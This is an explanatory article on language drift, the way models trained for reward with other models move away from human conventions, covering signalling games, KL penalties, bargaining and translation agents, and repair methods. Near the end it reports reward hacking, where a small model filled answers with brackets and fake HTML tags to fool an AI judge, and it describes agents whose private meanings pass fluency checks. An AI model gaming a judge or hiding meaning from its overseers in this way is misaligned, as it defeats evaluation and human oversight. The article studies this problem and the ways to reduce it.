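# Drift away from human conventions when models learn from other machines

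## Conventions, and why machines that learn from each other need not keep the human ones

People who share a language, a game or a profession also share many habits that could have been different, such as which word names which animal, what a partner's move at cards is meant to hint at, and what a helpful answer usually looks like. An AI model picks up such habits when it learns from human text or human play. It can lose them when its further training comes from other models or its own output, because that training often rewards a result regardless of which habits produce it. Researchers have observed this in negotiating chatbots, game-playing agents, and language models that write and grade text for one another. How far a model drifts, and how hard the drift is to prevent or reverse, varies greatly between these settings.

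### What makes something a convention

The standard account of conventions comes from the philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969). Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people want their choices to fit together and more than one combination would work. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, local telephone calls used to cut out after three minutes. Both parties wanted to be reconnected, so one had to redial while the other waited. Residents settled on the original caller redialling. The called party or the older of the two could have redialled instead, with only a little more trouble.

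The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition in five clauses, all of which must be common knowledge in the group. Everyone conforms to the regularity, expects everyone else to conform, has roughly the same preferences as the others about the possible combinations of actions, and prefers general conformity provided that all but at most one person conform. The fifth clause requires an alternative regularity, incompatible with the actual one, to which everyone would prefer general conformity on the same condition. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes Lewis's account as arguably the received view, and gives greetings as the classic example, with some groups shaking hands, some bowing, and some kissing on the cheek.

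The clause about the rival makes conventions arbitrary and matters most for machines. Lewis applied it to language. Welsh speakers use Welsh because their neighbours do, and they could use another language if their neighbours used that. Some features of language are not conventions. For example, no human language relies on ultrasonic whistles, because people cannot hear them.

Software may not be capable of having expectations, let alone common knowledge, but the philosopher Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that Lewis asked too much even of people here. An isolated tribe might believe its language to be the only possible one, and its words would still be conventional, because the arbitrariness lies in the situation and not in anyone's beliefs. Work on AI tends to use this less demanding definition. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) treats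 a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives, which applies to people and neural networks alike. The alternatives would have worked about equally well, but Lewis did not require exact equality, and small differences between them matter a good deal once a training algorithm acts on them.

### Where human habits enter training

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example outputs. If people wrote the examples, the model also learns their conventions.

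Reinforcement learning trains a model without examples. The model produces an output and receives a score called a reward, and training makes the rewarded outputs more likely, whatever form they take. In self-play, the agent's partners or opponents are copies of itself or agents trained alongside it. Emergent communication is the signalling that such agents, given no human language, develop because it increases their reward.

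Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brings people back as judges. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic steps as training a model that can follow a user's questions, collecting people's preferences between its outputs, training a second model to predict those preferences, and using the second model's scores as the reward. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has a model make the comparisons instead. The AI company Anthropic introduced the term along with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares answers against written principles. People still write the principles but no longer judge each pair of answers.

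Synthetic data is training text written by a model, and it can be used at any of these stages. In supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data, the model still learns by imitation, but it imitates another machine.

### Why reward cannot pick out the human code

Lewis also introduced the signalling game, the simplest model of how words get meanings. A speaker sees one of n objects and sends one of n words. A listener, who cannot see the object, hears the word and picks an object. Both score 1 if the listener picks the object the speaker saw, and 0 otherwise.

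*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) introduces the subject with a game of two objects and two words. Two codes work perfectly, and each assigns the words to the objects the opposite way round from the other. The players can learn one of them by simple reinforcement, which can be pictured with urns. The speaker has an urn for each object, filled with balls that stand for words, and draws a ball to decide which word to send. The listener has an urn for each word, filled with balls that stand for objects. After a success, each player returns the ball they drew and adds another of the same kind. A little early luck tips the urns towards one code, and further successes reinforce it. The procedure doesn't depend on what the words mean to anyone else.

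With n objects and n words, the speaker can give the first object any of the n words, the second any of the remaining n − 1, and so on, which makes n! perfect codes. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, points out that any reshuffling of the signals in a perfect code yields another perfect code, so their meaning is "purely conventional". For ten objects, the code that people use is one of 3,628,800 that all earn full reward.

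Suppose two pairs of agents are trained separately and each reaches a perfect code, with every code equally likely. Each pair scores 100% when its own speaker and listener work together. If the speaker from one pair is matched with the listener from the other, the speaker's word for any object has a one in ten chance of being the word this listener connects with it. The average score is therefore 10%, no better than guessing, and in about 37% of such pairings the listener gets every object wrong. A person in the listener's place would do equally badly.

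Cross-play is testing an agent with partners from a separate training run, or with people. A drop in the score is the usual evidence that agents have private conventions but, as Fukushima and Puphal remark, it shows only that a convention existed, not what it was or whether humans share it.

The training loss for larger learning agents doesn't favour human conventions either. Rita, Tallec and colleagues proved in *Emergent Communication* (2022) that the loss in a signalling game splits into two terms. An information term measures how ambiguous the speaker's messages are, and reaches zero when every message refers to a single object. A co-adaptation term measures how far the listener is from the best possible reading of that speaker. Neither term depends on human language, so a pair can drive both to zero with any of the n! codes.

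Learners do not always reach a perfect code. Skyrms notes that with three or more objects, a pair can settle into using one word for two of them, with the listener picking the more likely one. Simulations of evolving populations end up there at a non-negligible rate. This failure keeps the reward below the maximum, but all perfect codes earn the same reward.

People also face many possible conventions, and they mostly settle on one by precedent, doing what worked last time and expecting others to do the same. Lewis observed that even a story about a past success can serve as a precedent if everyone has heard it. For a machine, the precedent comes from human data, which might be labelled examples, a human partner, or a listener trained on human descriptions. The machine needs some such source because the payoffs do not contain information about what people already do.

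In the ten-object game, if a pair learns the human words for k of the objects and invents its own code for the rest, a human listener will understand k + 1 objects on average, for any k up to nine. With five labelled objects, 120 codes are still possible and average success is 60%. With nine, success is 100%, because only one word is left for the tenth object. Natural languages need proportionally fewer examples, because their parts recur and one example can bear on many sentences.

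### Drift in form, in meaning and in use

In practice, a model usually learns a human language before it trains for reward. The concern is that its wording or meanings will move away from human usage during that training, which is called language drift. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift, using a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick it out.

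Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar. After training for reward, one speaker produced "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the word. The researchers measured this drift by the probability an ordinary language model gives the message.

In semantic drift, sentences stay well formed but their words change meaning. For example, one speaker used "tree" where a person would have said "ground". The main measure of this drift was the probability of the message given the picture, supplemented by the number of words the message shared with human captions.

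Pragmatic drift is a gap between what the trained listener takes from a message and what a person takes from it. It is the hardest kind of drift to see, because the text may look normal. Lazaridou and colleagues estimated it by comparing the trained listener's scores with people's. In the most extreme case, agents that had invented their code from scratch scored 98% together on the harder pairs of scenes, while people listening to the same speaker scored 50%, which is chance.

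A more telling test removed the other two kinds of drift by letting the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the scene, so every message was fluent English and true. When the only part of the speaker being trained was the component that chose the caption, people understood its messages slightly better than the trained listener did, 92% against 88%. When training could also adjust the visual systems of both agents, the trained listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. In one round the speaker's message was "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both scenes, so a person could only guess, yet the trained listener chose correctly. The two agents had settled on some further meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or something about the brightness of the pixels. The gap is modest and the task is small, but checking the messages for bad grammar or false statements could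 not have revealed that private meaning.

### Anchoring a model to human behaviour

The usual defence is a human anchor: a penalty, or a mixture of human data, that keeps a model close to human behaviour while it trains for reward. The penalty normally uses the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write h(y) for the probability that a reference model of human behaviour gives to an output y, π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to it, and r(y) for its reward. Training then maximises

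average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ h), where KL(π ‖ h) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / h(y)].

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π assigns more probability to outputs that are rare under h. The number β sets how strongly departures from the reference are penalized.

This problem has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives log π(y) = log h(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. Hence

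π*(y) = h(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The form is an old one: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics.

If two outputs earn the same reward, they have the same exponential factor and keep the ratio they had in the reference. All the perfect codes tie in the ten-object game, so any anchor at all is enough in principle to make the optimum favour the human code as strongly as the reference does. If another code earns more reward than the human one, the optimum favours the human code over it less strongly than the reference does.

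Suppose the reference gives the human code a probability of 99% and a private code 1%, and the private code earns 0.05 more reward, perhaps because it is a little shorter or the partner misreads it less often. The solution multiplies the private code's odds by exp(0.05/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | Final share of the private code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.6% |
| 0.02 | 12.2 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 148 | 60% |
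| 0.005 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The reward advantage is the same in the first and third rows, but a tenfold cut in β takes the private code from rare to majority use. The private code overtakes the human one when β falls to about 0.011, and a developer could not tell from the reward alone that this threshold was near.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training on a noisy reward that can favour bad answers, and finds a matching pattern as training proceeds. Any positive KL penalty creates a stable resting point short of total collapse, but that point can lie arbitrarily close to collapse as β shrinks. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that real networks may be unable to represent the ideal solution. It predicts that with a small β, such a network will tend to concentrate on a handful of rewarded outputs and lose the variety of the reference model, which the penalty was meant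 to preserve.

A KL penalty also barely discourages some kinds of drift. In experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues, the penalty repaired most of the damage that fine-tuning for reward had done to a speaker's grammar, and raised people's success with that speaker from 62% to 69%. People did better still, at 78%, with the original captioning model, which had never been trained for reward. A plausible reason is that the penalty applies to the speaker's wording. "Mike has a hat" is an ordinary thing to say about the picture, so a speaker that uses it with a private meaning incurs almost no penalty.

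A penalty for moving away from a reference model preserves human conventions only to the extent that the reference model follows them. In RLHF, the reference is commonly the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. If a machine wrote the fine-tuning examples, the penalty keeps the new model close to that machine's habits.

### How hard a drifted habit is to correct

A developer who wants to restore the human convention will care how much human data the correction takes, whether it extends to situations the data did not cover, and whether it survives later training. A correction may do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

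The amount of human feedback used in training depends partly on money. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement by a leading model costs less than a cent. Ten thousand comparisons would therefore cost at least about $10,000 if people made them and under $100 if a model did. Developers are therefore tempted to let models do the judging, even on questions that only people can answer.

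How much a correction covers depends on how well the model generalises from its training examples. In the ten-object game, learning five human words reveals nothing about the other five except which words remain. Language models generalise much better, though how well depends on the training method. Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of particular words after text that resembles the examples, whereas RLHF scores whole responses against each other and generalises far better across domains. A test of a correction has to include cases unlike the training examples, because otherwise it can't show whether the model has changed its habit or only memorised a list.

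Lambert reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that a model's loss of earlier skills tracks its KL divergence from its starting point, measured on the new task's prompts, with an R² of 0.96. Reinforcement learning moved models less than supervised fine-tuning for the same gain on the new task, because it trains on outputs the model already tends to produce. A restored human habit can presumably be lost in the same way as any other skill, so later training that moves the model a long way could undo the correction, even if that training covers a quite different subject.

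Resuming the original training is worse. Suppose human examples bring the private code in the table back down to 1%, and training for the same reward then continues with β at 0.01. The optimum doesn't depend on where training began, so the private code rises back towards 60%. The developer could hold it at 1.6% by changing only the reference, but would have to lower the code's reference probability to about one in 9,000. Removing the code's 0.05 advantage from the reward would instead hold it at 1%.

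## Negotiating and translating agents that stopped using ordinary English

Between 2017 and 2021, several research groups ran versions of the same experiment. They taught a model some English from human examples, trained it further for reward with another model as its partner, and then checked how its English had changed. The models were tiny by present standards, but their tasks had clear scores, so the researchers could measure how much English the models lost and how much reward they gained by losing it.

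### Facebook's bargaining agents

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Mike Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook's AI laboratory built agents that bargained in English over five to seven items, which were books, hats and balls. Each side has private values for the items that add up to 10 points, and the values overlap enough that the two sides can't both get everything they want. They exchange messages until one of them marks the deal as done, and then each separately states who gets what. If the statements conflict, or the two give up without a deal, both score zero.

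To collect examples in English, the researchers paid online workers 15 cents a dialogue for 5,808 negotiations between people, on the order of $1,000 in total. They trained a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model, to imitate these dialogues. The imitator wrote fluently but gave in too easily, so they trained it further by reinforcement learning. It negotiated against a second copy of the imitator, and its reward was the points it earned from each deal.

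When both copies learned at once, they diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore froze the opponent, so that only one agent learned, and made one update on the human dialogues after every four updates for reward. A frozen opponent keeps reading messages as the human data taught it to, so an agent gains nothing by inventing a code. With both measures in place, the wording changed only a little. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on human messages from new negotiations. Lewis and colleagues note that some of this rise may reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English.

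The paper mentions the divergence from English only in passing, as the reason for freezing one agent, and prints no sample of it. The researchers wanted agents that could bargain with people, so they changed the training and kept working on the agents. Popular accounts said instead that two chatbots had invented a secret language and that Facebook had to shut them down. The researchers did not test whether the drifted messages carried any private meaning, so their evidence does not support calling them a language.

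Training against a frozen opponent kept the agent's words English, but its habits still differed from people's. The reward-trained agent beat the imitator by 7.1 points to 4.2 but lost to people by 4.3 to 5.0, scoring slightly less against them than the plain imitator's 4.7. It reached a deal in 67% of its negotiations with people, compared with 77% for the imitator. The strongest version, which also simulated how the conversation might continue before choosing each message, beat people by 4.6 to 4.2 but reached a deal only 57% of the time, compared with 80% when people bargained with each other.

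Two of the agent's habits explain much of the trouble. It tended to repeat the same demand in new words, which worked better on the imitator than on people, who often took zero points rather than give in. It also tended to open messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, a message that began that way usually came at the end, and the other side rarely argued further. The agent had apparently learned that these words stop an imitator from arguing, but people found them frustrating.

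### French to German by way of English

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) wanted a game in which they could compare every message with what the agent should have written. They used two translation models as agents, one from French to English and one from English to German, both first trained on transcripts of TED talks. The first agent reads a French photo caption and writes an English message. The second sees only that message and has to produce the German caption.

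The first agent's reward is the log probability that the second agent assigns to the correct German sentence, and the second learns by supervised training to produce that sentence from the first agent's message. Training does not score the English. The dataset includes a human English caption for every photo, but the researchers used those captions only for measurement. They also had to cap each message at the length of the French sentence, because otherwise the first agent kept repeating the same word.

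They measured both languages with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much a translation's words and phrases overlap with those of a human translation.

| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the TED talks | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second agent only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both agents, German reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| The same, plus image grounding | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| The same, plus a Wikipedia language model | 21.6 | 26.9 |
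| The same, plus the Wikipedia model and grounding | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| The same, plus a caption language model | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| The same, plus the caption model and grounding | 26.2 | 27.9 |

Training for the German reward alone cut the English score by more than half. Freezing the first agent kept its English intact and still achieved about three-quarters of the improvement in German, so letting its English drift added only the remaining two points.

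The two repairs are extra terms in the first agent's reward. The language-model term is the log probability that an ordinary English model gives to the message. The grounding term comes from a separate model that matches captions to photos, and it measures how well the message identifies the right photo. Neither term needs human translations of the captions, but the language-model term needs English text and the grounding term needs captioned photos.

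Both repairs also raised the German score. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints helped by confining the search to a smaller and more stable set of languages. Such constraints can only lower the reward of the best possible solution, but training often fails to find that solution. The kind of human text mattered more than the amount. A language model trained on photo captions preserved the English better than one trained on Wikipedia, and better than one trained on Wikipedia and two sets of captions together, which scored 23.6.

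### Fluent English with the wrong meaning

Without a constraint, the messages soon became garbled. For "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table", the first agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" until it reached the length limit. The second agent still produced the German for an older man, so it had learned to infer the man from a message that no longer mentioned one.

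One trained pair of agents used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human English had "child", although no training text connected the two words. As in any signalling game, the swap does not reduce the reward once the second agent has learned to translate "punk" as *Kind*.

The language-model term restored the grammar without fully restoring the meaning. With it, the old man's message became "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", which is close to English but has lost the colour of the jacket. The German lost it too. The same pattern appeared in a separate set of TED sentences, where the researchers measured how often the agent used a word that was in the human translation. With the term added, the rate rose from 57% to 72% for determiners such as "the" but fell from 32% to 21% for adjectives. A language model gives common words higher probability, so an agent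 can score well by leaving out specific ones.

Adding the grounding term brought adjectives back to 33% and raised verbs from 18% to 26%. The researchers found no swaps like "punk" in the grounded pairs, whereas a few had survived under the language-model term alone. The grounded messages scored slightly worse for fluency than the ungrounded ones but matched the human English better, so a developer who monitored only fluency would have preferred the pair that had drifted further.

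### Choosing sentences without retraining the speaker

Translation scores measure human understanding only indirectly. Lazaridou and colleagues tested it directly with an image-reference game, in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a person acts as the listener. They collected 400 human judgements for each speaker, on pairs of scenes chosen to look alike. One speaker had trained for reward and on human captions at the same time, with most of the weight on the reward. It succeeded 94% of the time with the listener it had trained with and 71% of the time with people. Raising the weight on the captions tenfold made its messages more fluent, but its success rate with people was 69%.

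Their best repair prevents the reward from changing the speaker's English. The researchers train a captioning model on human captions and then freeze it. For each picture, the model proposes 20 captions and a second component, the reranker, picks one. The reward trains only the reranker. Ordinary training for reward changes the same weights that store grammar and word meanings, so any change that helps the partner can damage the speaker's English. The search is also much easier, because the reranker chooses among 20 sentences, while an ordinary speaker chooses each word from a vocabulary of 2,685.

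The reranker's scoring method also affected the results. One version had no constraint on how it scored the candidates. It reached 92% with its own listener and 81% with people, and it was the speaker that used "tree" for the ground. Some of the captioner's proposals are inaccurate, and this reranker could favour an inaccurate caption that its listener had learned to interpret. Another version multiplied the probability that the frozen captioner gave to the caption for that picture by the reranker's own estimate of how likely a listener would be to pick the right scene after hearing it. This version scored 83% with its own listener and 86% with people. Randomly chosen captions that humans had written for the scene scored 81%.

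The better reranker earned a training reward of 83%, well below the 94% earned by the speaker that people understood worse, so anyone choosing between the two by reward would have chosen the wrong one.

Lazaridou and colleagues also tried freezing the listener, as Facebook had frozen its opponent. Their frozen listener had been trained on captions selected to tell the two scenes apart. Using it raised the free-scoring reranker's accuracy with human listeners from 81% to 86%, and that of a speaker fine-tuned under a KL penalty from 69% to 75%. The speaker trained on both reward and captions did not improve.

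Reranking prevents some drift but can't reverse drift that has already happened, since it relies on a captioner that never drifted. It also works only if at least one of the 20 candidates is useful. The researchers expected it to do poorly with a general language model such as GPT-2, whose samples might have little to do with the situation.

### Seeded iterated learning

Captioned photos and frozen captioners suit tasks with pictures, but Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, looked for a repair that would work for any task. They borrowed an idea from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A learner who hears only part of a language picks up its regular patterns more easily than its oddities, so brief learning tends to filter out the oddities. If drift consists largely of oddities, brief learning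 should remove it.

The method starts from a pair of agents that already know some human language. In the translation game it runs as follows:

1. Copy both current agents, the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together for reward for 4,000 steps.
3. Have the teacher that writes English produce messages for the training captions.
4. Train the student writer to imitate those messages, for only 200 steps.
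5. Train the student reader for 300 steps to work with the new student writer, and go back to the first step.

After the initial training, the method uses no human English, but its reward training still needs the human captions in French and German. Lu and colleagues repeated the French–English–German game with a different training algorithm, so their scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The main method they compared theirs with combined reward training and continued training on the TED translations, at various weights.

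| Method | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| No joint training | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| First agent frozen | 29.4 | 22.0 |
| Reward only | 14.5 | 27.1 |
| Reward plus human data, weight 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 |
| Reward plus human data, weight 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Reward plus human data, weight 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 |

Seeded iterated learning kept the English score at its starting level and achieved the highest reward. Its lead over the human-data mixture is small when the mixture's weight is right. Its main advantage is that researchers don't need to find that weight or obtain human English that suits the task.

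The filter seems to work for the reason the researchers gave, since in most rounds an ordinary language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's. But in a simpler game with made-up words, training the teachers too long before each imitation gave poor results, because they had already drifted by the time the students copied them.

The method prevents drift only while it runs. When the researchers stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with plain reward training, the English score began to fall sharply each time while the German kept improving.

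A KL penalty did surprisingly badly in the same game, and produced worse English and worse German than no penalty at all. The negative of the KL divergence from a reference can be split into two parts:

−KL(π ‖ h) = H(π) + average of log h(y) under π.

The first part, H(π), is the entropy of the agent's messages, which grows as they become more varied, so the penalty rewards the agent for being unpredictable. The second part rewards messages that are likely under the reference model. Lu and colleagues blame the entropy term for the failure. Results improved when they removed it, though the English still drifted more than under their own method. Their reference was a general caption model with no access to the French sentence, which may have made the drift worse. A reference given the French would at least have favoured varied messages about the right photo.

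Average scores don't show some odd failures. The agent trained by seeded iterated learning described a man in a harness climbing a rock wall as "a man that the datawall of the datad". Rare words caused many of these failures. In a small test, 22 raters who saw the French sentence preferred this agent's English to the reward-only agent's in 88% of comparisons, but to the human caption in only 22%.

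Later the same year, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, ran the methods for longer and found a weakness in each. The English of agents trained with the human-data mixture stayed stable until about 150,000 training steps, then suddenly collapsed in every run. A higher weight on the human data delayed the collapse but lowered the reward. Agents trained with seeded iterated learning kept writing acceptable English, but they gave a lower probability to real human translations, which means they became worse models of how people write.

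The combined method adds the human data to the teachers' reward training and leaves the students' imitation unchanged. It avoided the collapse, ended with the best English score and earned about the same German reward as the other two. It also recovered part of the lost fit to human translations, though the plain mixture still fit them better.

The collapse coincided with a conflict between the two kinds of training. The researchers compared the directions in which the reward and the human data pushed the first agent's weights. These were unrelated for a long time, but began to oppose each other around the point of collapse. This opposition did not occur in the combined method. The human data came from TED talks and the rewarded task from photo captions, so the difference in subject matter may partly explain the conflict. Adding human data to the students' imitation stage worked less well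 and was very sensitive to the proportion of human data.

### One listener for several tasks

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, started from the observation that human words keep their meanings partly because people use them for many purposes. They first proved a result for a tiny signalling game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and says "push red" or "push blue", and an executor pushes a button. The correct button is red for the triangle and blue for the square. The probability that the instructor names the correct button is p, and the probability that the executor pushes the button named is q.

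Training for reward changes p at a rate of q − ½, and q at a rate of p − ½. Adding these rates shows that p + q − 1 changes at a rate equal to its own value, so it never changes sign. If p + q starts above 1, the pair ends up using English. If it starts below 1, both probabilities fall to zero, and the pair earns full reward with "push red" meaning "push blue". For example, an executor that understands English 70% of the time will unlearn it if its instructor starts out using English correctly only 20% of the time.

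A second game swaps the correct buttons and has its own instructor but shares the executor. Both instructors start with the same habits, so the second also says "push red" for a triangle with probability p, although blue is now the right button. If the first instructor moves the executor away from English, the second moves it back by the same amount, so the effects cancel at the start. After that, q changes at a rate of p₁ − p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two instructors' values of p, and this difference grows as long as q is above one half. An executor that starts out better than chance at English therefore improves, however poor the instructors are. The proof covers only agents with a single adjustable number and instructors with identical starting points.

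The researchers then tried the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build units such as archers and dragons, and attack the enemy's base. Both agents first learned English from a dataset of 76,045 human instructions, paired with the actions people took on them. The instructor could choose only from the 500 most common human instructions, so people had written every message it could send, and only the meaning could drift.

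The language did drift, and an executor told to make a swordman would sometimes make a spearman. The spearman is slightly stronger overall under the game's rules, so an executor that misread the instruction this way won more games, and training reinforced the misreading. A small difference in reward between two otherwise equivalent codes was enough to change what a word meant.

For the multitask version, the researchers created variants of the game by changing how well each type of unit fights the others. Each variant had its own instructor, but all of them shared one executor. When the agents received orders to build units, their probabilities of building a wrong type, summed across all the types, came to 2.98 after ordinary training and 1.98 after multitask training. Multitask training thus prevented about a third of this drift, whereas in the tiny game it had eliminated the drift entirely.

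A second test paired each executor with an instructor that imitated people and had never trained with it. The multitask executor won 61% of its games and the ordinary one 48%, which Jacob and colleagues take as further evidence of reduced drift. Much of this gap probably reflects general skill, because the multitask executor also won more often when each played with its own instructor (77% against 66%), and changing partners lowered both win rates by similar amounts.

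Multitasking raised the win rate in three of the four versions of the game tested. In the fourth, it lowered the win rate from 82% to 79%, or from 91% to 84% with three times as much training. The method required no new human data, but it did require training games in every variant. It also needs a task whose rules someone can vary without making the shared words meaningless.

### Resets, and tests on newer models

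Elastic Reset lets a model drift during reward training and repeatedly pulls it back. The method keeps a running average of the model's weights, which lags behind the model. At intervals, it replaces the model with this average, resets the average to the original, undrifted model, and resumes training. Replacing the model discards its most recent changes, and resetting the average prevents it from slowly drifting along with the model.

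Elastic Reset reverses part of the drift on every cycle without new human data, if the developer still has the original model. Each reset also lowers reward somewhat, but the model regains it quickly because the averaged weights keep part of what it learned. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023) reports the best results to that date in the translation game and on a film-review task with GPT-2. It also reports higher reward with less loss of earlier abilities for Llama-7B trained to answer technical questions. The paper plots reward against drift throughout training, which is fairer than comparing single scores because almost any method can avoid drift by learning very little.

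Llama-7B is much closer to a modern chat model than the recurrent networks of the earlier experiments. Seeded iterated learning and multitask training do not seem to have had a comparable test on current models, but reference resets, a recent relative of Elastic Reset, have. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) studied this method, which periodically makes the current model the new reference for the KL penalty without resetting the model itself.

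A stronger reward model compared the models' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. Reference resets raised the share of wins from 62% to 78% for a one-billion-parameter model. The share also rose for two of the three other models tested and stayed about the same, at 82%, for the third. These win rates measure the stronger reward model's preferences, and are only weak evidence of whether the wording stayed human.

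In theory, resetting the reference should make drift easier. Ackermann and colleagues show that the ideal solution after i rounds of resetting is the same as with a fixed reference and a penalty of β/i. In the earlier example of a private code with a 0.05 advantage in reward, ten rounds at β = 0.1 would raise the code's share from 1.6% to 60%. In practice, lowering β did not match the results of resetting, so the ideal solution is a poor guide to what training does over a limited number of steps. It does show that when the reference moves with the model, the penalty no longer ties the model to human language.

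Their preferred method, which needs no reference model, steers training away from solutions in which small changes to the model's weights would sharply change the reward, on the theory that a judge's mistakes tend to produce narrow peaks in the reward. In one test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned school mathematics with another model as judge. Its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a safeguard, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the new method. In similar runs without a safeguard, a smaller model filled its answers with brackets and made-up HTML tags that fooled the judge but would have been useless to a person.

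Some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a program can check the answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) finds language drift in current models trained this way on unfamiliar tasks, and proves that such training cannot limit drift without also limiting expected reward. This is consistent with the translation games, where constraints improved both scores because the agents searched badly and English kept them away from poor solutions. An agent that searches well enough to find the best code available can lose more reward by keeping to English.

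## Human examples before or after self-play: a direct test

The repairs in the translation games all started from agents that already knew some English. Much research on emergent communication instead let agents invent a language through self-play and connected it to a human one later. This order is attractive because self-play needs no people, while human examples take time and money to collect. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested the two orders against each other in *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*. They call any combination of self-play and imitation "supervised self-play", which also covers the mixture of reward and human data in the translation game.

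### Two games and a speaker from outside

In the object-reconstruction game, a speaker sees an object with six properties, such as colour and shape. Each property takes one of ten types, such as blue or triangular, so there are a million possible objects. The speaker sends six words from a vocabulary of 60, and the listener has to rebuild the whole object from them. The target language is an artificial substitute for a human one, made by a program that gives each type its own word.

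The image game uses real English. A speaker describes a photograph, and the listener must pick it out from among nine distractors, so guessing succeeds 10% of the time. The examples are captions that people wrote for two public photo collections, with the captions' vocabulary reduced to 100 words.

In both games, the researchers tested the listener on target-language descriptions of objects or photographs it had not seen in training, so a private code between the trained agents could not raise its score. For the object game, they counted how many examples the listener needed to reach 95% accuracy. For the image game, they compared accuracy with the number of examples fixed at 10,000.

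They then varied how many of the examples the agents imitated before any self-play, from none to all. In both games, the listener did best when all the examples came first. In the object game, adding self-play beat imitation alone only once the agents had imitated about 17 examples in the initial phase.

Part of the explanation is that inventing a language is hard. If a speaker's messages carry no information, the listener does best to ignore them, and the speaker then gains nothing by making them informative. The languages that do emerge also usually have quite a different structure from human ones.

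To check for other problems, Lowe and colleagues removed both of these. They wrote a program to produce "invented" languages with exactly the structure of the target language, differing only in which word named which type and in the order of the properties. A listener that learned from 50 of these languages and then from examples of the target still needed about three times as many of those examples as a listener that learned from 50 agents trained on the target first.

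### Correcting four words out of ten

Lowe and colleagues looked for the cause in a much smaller game, with one property, ten types and ten words. Agents trained by self-play consistently solve it by settling on one of the 10! perfect codes. If human examples then teach them the human meanings of four words, the other six keep their old meanings because they don't appear in the examples.

Each of those six words has a four in ten chance of still naming one of the four types that the corrected words now name. On average, 2.4 of the six duplicate a corrected word, and 2.4 types have no word. There are no duplicates only if the four corrected words already named the same four types in some order, which happens in one case out of 210. The human examples give the agents no reason to remove the duplicates, since the agents can imitate the four words perfectly however they use the other six.

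When the order is reversed, the agents learn the four human words and then play. A duplicate now lowers their reward, so self-play tends to assign the six remaining words to the six remaining types, one each. The result is a complete code that agrees with all the human examples.

The agents' code is still mostly invented. As in the earlier ten-object game, a code with four human words and six invented ones matches human usage for 5 of the ten types on average, compared with 4.6 after the opposite order. The order hardly affects whether a person could use the code, although it greatly affects whether the code works for the agents.

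The much larger saving in the six-property game probably arises because each example links six words to six types without marking which word belongs to which type. Self-play penalises codes that give two words the same meaning, which helps rule out wrong pairings that the examples alone would allow.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, had already proved a related result for games in which following a convention brings a higher reward the more closely a partner follows it. Suppose the players take turns adopting the best reply to each other's strategy. If they first overwrite part of their starting strategies with actions observed in an existing group, every starting point that would have led to the group's convention still does, and with suitable observations some others do too.

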